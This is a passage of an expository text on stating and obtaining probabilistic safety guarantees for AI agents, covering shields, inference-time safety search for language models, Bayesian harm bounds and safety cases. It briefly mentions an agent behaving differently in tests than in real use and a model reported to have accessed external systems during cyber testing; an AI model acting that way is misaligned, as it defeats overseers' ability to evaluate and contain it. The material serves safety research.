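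For example, each wait may carry a 1 percent risk that someone knocks over the clamp and ruins the joint. The factor 0.99ⁿ is then the probability that the joint survives n waits, and 0.927 is the actual probability of success. The agent has corrected a model that left out a risk, without changing its objective.

Waiting can also be a disadvantage because it takes time the agent could use for other work. Suppose a workshop has only one clamp, so the agent can start gluing a new joint only after committing the previous one. With n waits and one step for committing, the workshop produces (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/(n + 1) sound joints per step. This rate is highest with one wait, when half the joints break, or two, when a quarter break. If each broken joint also cancels the value of 100 sound ones, the best number of waits rises to ten, and only about one joint in a thousand breaks. The example needs no separate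 discount factor, because each wait delays the next joint.

If delay does not matter, penalizing it misrepresents the agent's objective. The original problem still has no best policy, so the agent must choose an arbitrary stopping point.

Discounting also fails to give the trust a sensible spending date if the benefits grow at a constant rate. Suppose the good that the money can do grows by 5 percent a year, and the trustees discount it by a factor g for each year of delay. If g is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952, waiting another year is always better, as before. If g is lower, the trustees should spend everything today. If g is exactly 1/1.05, all dates are equally good. For the joint, any g below one makes a finite number of waits optimal, because the gain from each further wait shrinks towards zero.

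## How to state a guarantee about an AI system

People who rely on an agent with a fixed policy need to know how likely that policy is to fail. They can't learn this from the statement "the chance of failure can be made as small as we like", because it can mean several things.

Suppose an AI agent moves companies' databases to new storage. It copies a database, checks the copy and then permanently deletes the original. One copy in ten is faulty. Each check detects a faulty copy with probability 0.9, independently of the other checks, and never rejects a good copy. If a check detects a fault, the agent starts again with a new copy. The migration fails if the agent deletes the original while the copy is faulty.

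A copy is good with probability 0.9. If the agent makes k checks, the copy is faulty but passes all of them with probability 0.1ᵏ⁺¹. If the copy fails a check, the agent starts again. The migration therefore fails with probability 0.1ᵏ⁺¹/(0.9 + 0.1ᵏ⁺¹), which is 1.1 percent for one check, 0.11 percent for two and about 1.1 in a million for five. As with the glued joint, success is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

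The developer's claim could stand for any of these statements.

| Exact statement | What a customer learns about the agent in use |
|---|---|
| For every ε > 0, some number of checks brings the risk per migration down to ε. | Nothing, until the developer says how many checks it makes |
| The agent in use fails with probability at most 0.12 percent per migration. | A bound for one migration, but not for a year of them |
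| For every ε > 0, some version fails with probability at most ε over its whole working life. | Nothing yet, but the developer can meet any lifetime limit that the customer names |
| The agent's risk per migration falls towards zero the longer it works. | Nothing about the early migrations or the total |
| The agent in use fails with probability zero. | The strongest of these promises, and false for this agent |

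A limit-sure result concerns a series of policies whose success probabilities get arbitrarily close to one, but a customer gets only one of these policies, which succeeds with probability 1 − ε for a particular ε. The developer has to state that ε and which policy achieves it.

### What the statement has to fix

A guarantee can concern reaching a goal, avoiding a harm, or both. An agent that never deletes an original database surely loses no data, but it finishes no migration. An agent that deletes every original at once finishes every migration but loses one database in ten. A developer who reports only the rate of data loss or only the rate of completion can improve that figure by making the other worse. If a policy causes harm with probability at most a and leaves the task unfinished with probability at most b, it finishes the task without causing harm with probability at least 1 − a −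 b. This bound need not hold if a and b come from different policies. If the developer claims that the risk of harm alone can be made arbitrarily small, the customer can ask for zero, because in a finite model some policy then surely avoids the harm.

The probability may be an average over different environments or a bound for the worst of them. Suppose the checks expose no faults on one brand of storage, which 1 percent of customers use. With five checks, these customers lose a database in one migration out of ten, and everyone else loses one in about a million. The average is 0.1 percent, which is far from the rate for either group. It also doesn't hold if somebody deliberately picks the bad brand.

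Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, which adds a further ambiguity. A failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every request fails with probability 1/1,000, or that the system always fails on one request in 1,000. Trying again usually helps in the first case but never in the second, where anyone who finds such a request can cause a failure whenever they like.

Every figure also depends on a model. If one faulty copy in a thousand has a fault that no check can expose, the risk per migration cannot fall below about one in 9,000, however many checks the agent makes. But the risk with two checks rises only from 0.11 to 0.12 percent.

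Finally, a smaller ε takes more time or more observations, and how much more varies enormously between problems. To go from a risk of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the database agent needs one more check per copy, and the agent with the glued joint needs 14 waits instead of 10. In the check automaton with x = 0.6, the blind problem from the undecidability proof, the number of rounds rises from about 158,000 to about 2.9 million. A guarantee that the risk can be made as small as we like is of little use to a customer who cannot wait that long.

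The developer might then write: "The agent makes five checks per copy. With probability at least 98.8 percent, it loses no database in a year of at most 10,000 migrations. It finishes each migration within three copies with probability at least 99.9 percent. This holds for every brand of storage on which at most one copy in ten is faulty and each check exposes a faulty copy with probability at least 0.9, independently of the other checks." This is less impressive than the original claim, but a customer can compare it with her needs and look for reasons it might be wrong.

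### Risk per action and risk over a lifetime

The developer's statement includes a time period because small risks add up. If each action fails independently with probability 10⁻⁶, the probability that n actions all succeed is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Number of actions | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Over an unlimited run, the agent fails with probability one, although a run without failure is possible. To keep the total risk over a million actions below 1 percent, the risk per action has to be about 10⁻⁸.

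The total risk of a run depends on whether its actions fail independently. It is never more than the sum of the risks of the single actions, but it can be much less. Suppose the only danger is a design flaw that exists with probability 10⁻⁶ and makes every action fail. Each action then fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and so does the whole run, even if it lasts a million actions. Over a million actions, a risk of 10⁻⁶ per action is therefore compatible with a total risk anywhere between one in a million and certainty.

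The total can also stay small if the risks shrink. If the first action has a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the risk halves with each later action, the total over an unlimited run is at most 2 · 10⁻⁶. If the risks are independent and all below one, an agent has a positive probability of never failing if and only if the sum of the risks is finite. Risks that merely tend to zero are not enough, as the machine that breaks down on day t with probability 1/t showed. An agent whose t-th action has a risk of 10⁻⁶/t also fails eventually with probability one, but it would need about e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ actions to reach a 63 percent chance of failure. Eventual failure can therefore be certain and still have no practical importance.

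The database agent can keep its total risk finite by slowly increasing the number of checks. If it makes 5 + 2 log₁₀ t checks, rounded up, for migration number t, the risk of that migration is about 10⁻⁶/t² or less, and the total over an unlimited number of migrations is below two in a million. The thousandth migration needs 11 checks and the millionth needs 17. But this works only if extra checks keep reducing the risk. If one copy in a billion has a fault that no check can expose, the agent will eventually lose a database with probability one, after roughly a billion migrations on average.

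A reserve can have a similar effect. Suppose a data centre has 12 spare disks, and every week its stock grows by one with probability 0.6 or shrinks by one with probability 0.4. The centre fails if the stock reaches zero. Even if these probabilities stay the same forever, the probability of ever running out is only (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 percent. If the centre survives the first few months, it has usually built up a larger stock, so it is less likely to fail later.

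An AI system that repeatedly rewrites its own code is an extreme case. If it makes a billion rewrites, each with an independent risk of 10⁻⁶ of corrupting its goals, the average number of corruptions is 1,000 and the probability of none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Keeping the total risk below 1 percent would require a risk of about 10⁻¹¹ per rewrite. If the system instead proves each rewrite safe, and all the proofs rest on the same axioms and the same model of its hardware, most of the remaining risk is that these shared assumptions are wrong, and that risk is not much greater for a billion rewrites than for one.

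*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models self-modification with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that such agents must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and that Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle to this. By this theorem, a standard theory of arithmetic can prove "if this theory proves P, then P is true" only if it already proves P. An agent therefore cannot use its axioms to show in general that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true statements. The agents in the procrastination paradox face a related problem when they decide whether to trust a later agent's proofs.

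Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents' properties persist from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. However, if an agent accepts each successor because it is probably safe, the total risk again depends on how the separate risks are related. If the errors are independent, a thousand handovers that are each 99.9 percent safe carry a 63 percent risk of at least one failure.

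### What tests can support

A developer who doesn't trust the model can test the agent instead, using the same calculation as for the 300 glued joints that all held. If the agent passes all n independent trials, the developer can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the trials fails, the 95 percent bound is about 4.7/n.

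| Bound on the failure probability | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Passing n tests puts an upper bound on an agent's failure rate, but that bound never reaches zero. An agent that fails once in n trials on average still has about a 37 percent chance of passing all n. Tests therefore cannot show that an agent succeeds with probability one. Showing that requires an argument based on how the agent and its environment work.

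Long periods are especially hard to test. To support a total risk below 1 percent over a million actions, a developer can test 300 complete runs of a million actions each, or test 300 million single actions and assume that their risks are independent and constant. Both require the same number of actions. For the self-modifying system above, supporting a risk of 10⁻¹¹ per rewrite would take 300 billion rewrites without a failure.

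The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose a million trials without a failure support a bound of three in a million, but 1 percent of real databases use a format that never came up in testing. The agent might fail on every one of them, so the trials support a bound of only about 1 percent for real use. More trials without that format would not lower it. If the agent can tell a test from real use, even a test with realistic databases may be weak evidence of what it will do later.

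Choosing a version by its trial results can also weaken the evidence. A version whose true failure probability is 3/n passes n trials without a failure about one time in twenty. If a developer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. If the developer then presents one that passed, its original trials support a weaker claim than fresh trials of that version would.

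### A hard constraint and a probable goal

Some customers want one requirement to hold without exception and another to hold with high probability. They might demand that the database agent never lose data and that it finish the migration with probability at least 99 percent. No policy satisfies both. A faulty copy can pass any number of checks, so the agent might lose data whenever it deletes an original. To satisfy the first requirement, it must never delete anything, so it finishes with probability zero. Similarly, an agent that must surely avoid the tiger can never open a door.

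Both requirements can be met if every check has some chance of proving that a good copy is good, because the agent can then wait for a proof, as it waited for the light above the set glue. So when the state is hidden, a hard constraint of this kind is useful only if the observations can sometimes rule out the danger completely.

Combining a hard constraint with a probabilistic goal can cause difficulties even when the agent sees the full state. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) studies agents that collect a payoff at every step. A window objective requires the agent, from some point on, to always reach a given average payoff within a bounded number of steps. The hard constraint sets a low average that the agent must meet in every possible outcome. The goal sets a higher average that the agent should meet with probability one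 (sure-almost-sure) or with probability at least 1 − ε for any chosen ε > 0 (sure-limit-sure).

This example has the same structure as Gaba's. A mining robot earns 1 per hour at an old seam. It can also go prospecting, which takes two hours and earns nothing. With probability 1/2 it finds a rich seam, where it earns 5 per hour forever, and otherwise it returns to the old one. The constraint is that, from some hour on, the robot's average hourly earnings starting from any hour are at least 1 over either the next hour or the next two hours. The goal is the same condition with 5 in place of 1.

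The robot can satisfy the constraint surely by staying at the old seam, or achieve the goal with probability one by prospecting until it succeeds, but it cannot do both. If it keeps prospecting for as long as it fails, one possible outcome is that it fails every time and violates the constraint infinitely often. If it gives up after N failed trips, it violates the constraint only finitely often, which is allowed, and achieves the goal with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. The combination is therefore sure-limit-sure but not sure-almost-sure. The gambler who must eventually stop tossing her coin is in the same position.

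The whole difference comes from an endless series of failures, which has probability zero. If the constraint had to hold only with probability one, the robot could prospect until it succeeded and would satisfy both requirements with probability one. By insisting that the constraint hold "whatever happens", the customer gives up a small positive probability of reaching the rich seam to rule out that endless series. This may be reasonable if she does not trust the probabilities in the model, but otherwise she should ask for probability one.

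The gap between limit-sure and almost-sure success also depends on the constraint allowing finitely many violations. If the robot must instead never enter certain states, one can delete every action that could leave it unable to guarantee avoiding them. When the robot can observe the state fully, this leaves an ordinary finite MDP, in which a goal of reaching some state is almost-sure whenever it is limit-sure.

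For the sure-limit-sure combination, the robot has to count its trips, and the count grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. It needs 7 trips for an ε of 1 percent and 14 for 0.01 percent. The count is much larger if success takes several lucky events in a row. If the robot reached the rich seam only after ten lucky turns in a row, each with probability 1/2, it would need about 4,700 attempts for an ε of 1 percent. Gaba's bounds on memory likewise grow with the logarithm of 1/ε and, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of states.

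Two separate guarantees do not always imply a joint one, even a limit-sure one. Suppose the robot cannot return to the old seam after leaving it, and each further hour of searching finds the rich seam with probability 1/2. Staying surely satisfies the constraint, and leaving achieves the goal with probability one. But after leaving, the robot might search forever without finding anything, which would violate the constraint. So any policy that surely satisfies the constraint has no chance of achieving the goal.

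Gaba proves that one can check the sure-limit-sure combination in two stages. The first stage deletes every state from which no policy satisfies the constraint surely. The second checks whether the goal is limit-sure in the rest of the model. In the first mine, the first stage deletes nothing, and the goal is limit-sure. In the second mine, it deletes the place where the robot searches, so the robot can no longer reach the rich seam. For windows of a fixed length, the check takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the window.

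## Methods that promise probabilistic guarantees for AI systems

A shield applies the idea behind Gaba's check to a running agent by blocking every action after which the agent might no longer be able to satisfy a hard constraint. Shields are especially useful for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error and so try actions before they know the consequences.

### Shields under partial observation

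Junges and colleagues compute shields from belief supports. They require the agent to reach a target with probability one and enter a bad state with probability zero. Here, a belief support is winning if some policy achieves both from that support.

1. Before the agent starts, an algorithm finds a set of winning supports.
2. While the agent acts, the shield keeps track of its current support.
3. At each step, the shield allows only actions after which the next support is certain to be in the set. The agent can choose among these in any way it likes.

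A larger set of winning supports gives the agent more freedom. In the Rocks task, the agent must deliver a valuable rock without collecting a dangerous one. On a version with 816 states, the algorithm took 226 seconds to find a policy that wins from the start, and by then it had found about 2 · 10¹³ winning supports. When it stopped after 753 seconds, it had found about 8 · 10²⁵.

A shield cannot make the agent finish its task. Junges and colleagues therefore require the agent to be fair, meaning that if it returns to a support infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action there infinitely often. They prove that every fair agent behind the shield succeeds with probability one. In the example of the glued joint with the light, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between waiting and committing is fair. But suppose that, once the light has come on, the agent commits with probability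 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. Then there is about a 58 percent chance that it never commits. A learning agent that gradually stops exploring can fail in the same way.

Shields of this kind do not help with tasks where success is only limit-sure. In the tiger problem, no shield exists for the whole task, and a shield that only had to keep the agent away from the tiger would block both doors forever.

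In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues combined these shields with neural networks that learn from rewards, using six grid tasks.

| Task | What the agent must do | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock and collect no dangerous one | 331 | 19 s |
| Refuel | cross the grid without a collision or an empty battery | 270 | 6 s |
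| Evade | reach a door without being caught by a faster robot | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Avoid | reach the opposite corner and keep away from patrols | 5,976 | 167 s |
| Intercept | meet a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Obstacle | leave a maze of traps, starting from an uncertain position | 37 | 2 s |

Their main results are for REINFORCE, a learning algorithm that makes actions more probable if they led to high rewards. The table shows how many of the 5,000 episodes had a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

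| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, even the trained agent broke the rules in about a fifth of its episodes. The zeros in the second row follow from the theorem, because the simulated world and the shield used the same model. They confirm that the software works, but not that the model would fit a real robot. The agent in the last row learned to act almost as if the shield were still on, but the theorem no longer applies once the shield is off.

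A shield can also speed up learning. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. In Evade, however, a random agent reaches the door in only 8 percent of episodes with the shield, compared with about 1 percent without it. The guarantee of reaching the target with probability one still holds, because it has no deadline and the episodes end after 350 steps. In Refuel, the shield sends the agent back to recharge whenever its battery might run out. An unshielded agent that takes this risk can often reach the goal in fewer than 13 steps.

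The shield needs only a list of possible transitions. Carr and colleagues prove that this list must be exactly right if the agent has to reach a target. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that can. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem reverses the condition, but the theorem itself is correct.) For example, if the light can come on in the model but never does in reality, the agent waits forever, which is safe but useless. If the model omits the possibility that the real light also comes on above wet glue, the shield may let the agent break the joint.

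It is hard to list every possible transition for an agent that uses computers. As eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. If a shield's model of the tests had omitted that possibility, the shield would not have protected against it.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies the same guarantee to agents that plan while they act. Newer work includes *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026).

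### Almost-sure safety for language models

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. The model sees the whole state, and the only randomness is in its choice of tokens.

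A second neural network, the cost model, gives each partial response a safety cost. The method minimizes a task cost, which measures how unhelpful the finished response is, while keeping the response's total safety cost within a fixed budget.

Many earlier methods limit only the average safety cost. If the budget is 10, nine responses out of ten cost nothing and the tenth costs 90, the average is 9, but a tenth of all responses are far over budget. Ji and colleagues instead require every response to stay within budget, except with probability zero. They add the remaining budget to the state. Leaving out a small discount, it changes by the rule

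new remaining budget = old remaining budget − safety cost of the latest step.

With a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4 and 5, the remaining budget is 7, then 3, then −2. Once it reaches zero or less, the task cost becomes infinite. The main theorem states that if the best policy has a finite average cost, it stays within budget with probability one. If it had a positive probability of running out of budget, its average cost would be infinite.

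Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which would normally describe limit-sure success, but they prove the stronger result that a single policy succeeds with probability exactly one. They also assume a maximum response length, which acts as a deadline, so almost-sure and sure success coincide and the best policy can never produce a response that is over budget. Such a policy exists if every prompt has at least one response within budget, such as a refusal.

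Finding the best policy would mean searching through an enormous number of possible texts. The practical method, InferenceGuard, searches only some of them.

1. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the language model.
2. It scores them by their task cost and gives a large penalty to those that are over budget. In one version, a smaller network called a critic also predicts which of them will end up over budget.
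3. It keeps the best quarter and continues from there.
4. If no continuation looks safe, it samples once more and avoids the tokens that failed. If that fails too, it carries on with an unsafe one.

The theorem does not cover this search. Ji and colleagues tested the search on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts for measuring safety, with a budget of 10. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, a language model with safety training. They compared the search with "best of 200", which generates 200 complete responses and chooses one, either by a weighted sum of task and safety cost or by the budget rule.

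| Method | Within budget, Alpaca | Within budget, Beaver | Seconds per response, Alpaca / Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29.5% | 75.9% | 1.1 / 1.2 |
| Best of 200, weighted sum | 54.2% | 85.8% | 58 / 58 |
| Best of 200, budget rule | 60.1% | 97.8% | 58 / 58 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 99.7% | 65 / 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 100% | 71 / 39 |

InferenceGuard is a large improvement, but with Alpaca about one response in eleven is still over budget. If each of the dataset's 3,400 test prompts was used once, the 100 percent result for Beaver implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of failure is at most about 0.09 percent.

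The same cost model guides the search and scores the results, so the table shows how well the search satisfies that model. People might judge some of the responses differently. A harmful response counts as safe if the cost model gives it a low cost. Raising the budget also makes more responses count as safe, even if the responses themselves stay the same. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, to later work. A version of the paper with a slightly different title, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (2026), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

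*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes a more modest claim. Its method uses a small sample to estimate how much weight to give the safety cost, then ranks responses by a score that combines reward and cost. When the method chooses among complete responses, this weight corresponds to the solution of an optimization problem with a limit on average cost. When it chooses token by token, the paper calls it a heuristic and claims no exact guarantee.

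### World model, specification and verifier

An advanced AI system may affect far more than a grid or the text of a response. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of approaches for such systems. Each has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
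- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

They argue that AI systems may soon be as safety-critical as the infrastructure that already has to meet high safety standards, so the standards for AI should be at least as strict. Above certain levels of risk or capability, they want to require developers to show that a system is safe.

The shield for a POMDP has the same three components. The list of possible transitions is the world model, the bad states and targets are the specification, and the algorithm that finds winning supports is the verifier. This shield's guarantee holds with probability one, but a specification can also allow a small probability of harm.

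The main objection is that the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. According to its model, the database agent with five checks per copy has a 1.1 percent chance of losing a database in a year of 10,000 migrations. If one in every thousand faulty copies has a fault that no check can expose, the true probability is about 67 percent. The 1.1 percent figure is calculated correctly, but from a model that leaves out such faults.

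A guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability 1 percent. The overall bound is then just over 1 percent. Proving a bound of one in a billion instead of one in a million would hardly change this, so further effort should go into the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach promising. They argue that it could plausibly be a feasible way to get satisfactory guarantees, and that the resulting systems could compete with AI systems that have none. The results on shields suggest that one way to make a world model safer is to include any event that might be possible, but the verifier may then approve very little.

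### A bound on the probability of harm

Another way to deal with uncertainty about the world is to use many models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) starts from a set of theories, each of which gives probabilities for the observations and for harm after each possible action. Each theory also has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. Nobody knows which theory is true, but the true one must be in the set.

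The first step is to show that the true theory's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. The reciprocal of this probability does not grow on average as data arrive. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a 1 percent chance of ever having 100 times his starting money. By the same reasoning, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior.

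For the second step, let pᵢ be the current probability of theory i, hᵢ the probability of harm that it predicts for an action, and q the prior of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ the largest value of pᵢhᵢ/(δq) over all theories i.

The bound holds because the true theory is one of the candidates. Its pᵢ is at least δq by the first step, so its value in the formula is at least the true probability of harm.

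A related result lets the agent ignore implausible theories. If it keeps every theory whose probability is at least α, for some α below δq, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never discards the true one. The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

For example, suppose there are three theories and δ is 0.01.

| Theory | Prior | Current probability | Predicted probability of harm |
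|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 in a million |
| B | 0.1 | 0.048 | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.002 | 30% |

The average prediction, weighted by the current probabilities, is only 0.06 percent. But every prior is at least 0.1, so the agent may discard only theories whose probability is below 0.001. Theory C remains, and the bound from the remaining theories is 30 percent. A guardrail using this bound would block the action. If more data lowered the probability of C to 0.0001, the agent could discard it, and the bound would fall to the 0.01 percent predicted by B. The formula without discarding would give 3 percent.

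With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check it before every action without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee is not almost sure, because misleading data can make the bound too low. A smaller δ makes this less likely but raises the bound, and δ = 0 gives no bound. The bound applies to each action separately, so the risks can still add up over the agent's lifetime.

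If the true theory is missing from the set, the proof does not apply. Adding theories makes this less likely but leaves a smaller prior for each. With 1,000 equally likely theories, each has a prior of 0.001, so for δ = 0.01 the agent must consider every theory with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. It may then block many harmless actions because of a theory that is almost certainly false. A real system would also have to calculate or approximate these probabilities, and the proof does not cover approximation errors.

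### Safety cases

A mathematical guarantee needs a separate argument that its assumptions are true. AI developers, including OpenAI, now propose safety cases, which can contain both the guarantee and that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

For the database agent, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for these customers for a year of at most 10,000 migrations. This could rest on four smaller claims:

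- according to the model, it loses a database during the year with probability at most 1.2 percent;
- the checks can expose the faults that occur on the customers' storage, and they fail independently of each other;
- the agent works in the same way in use as in the tests;
- the customers can tolerate this risk, because they keep backups.

The first claim has a mathematical proof. The second and third need evidence, such as records of past faults, tests with deliberately damaged copies, and monitoring after release. The fourth is partly a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which can't be proved mathematically.

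A safety case therefore makes a different kind of claim from a theorem about almost-sure or limit-sure success. It concerns one system in one context, need not include a mathematical proof, and can be convincing even if the probability of failure is above zero. For example, a developer might argue from test results that a model lacks the skills to carry out a serious cyberattack. If the model has those skills, the developer would need a different argument, such as one based on restricted network access. A shield or a harm bound could be part of this argument, together with evidence that the mathematical model it relies on fits the real system.

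A safety case with many steps can be weaker than any single step. If reviewers are 95 percent confident in each of the four claims about the database agent, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 percent. A more exact calculation for the first claim would not lower this probability much, because most of the doubt concerns the other three.
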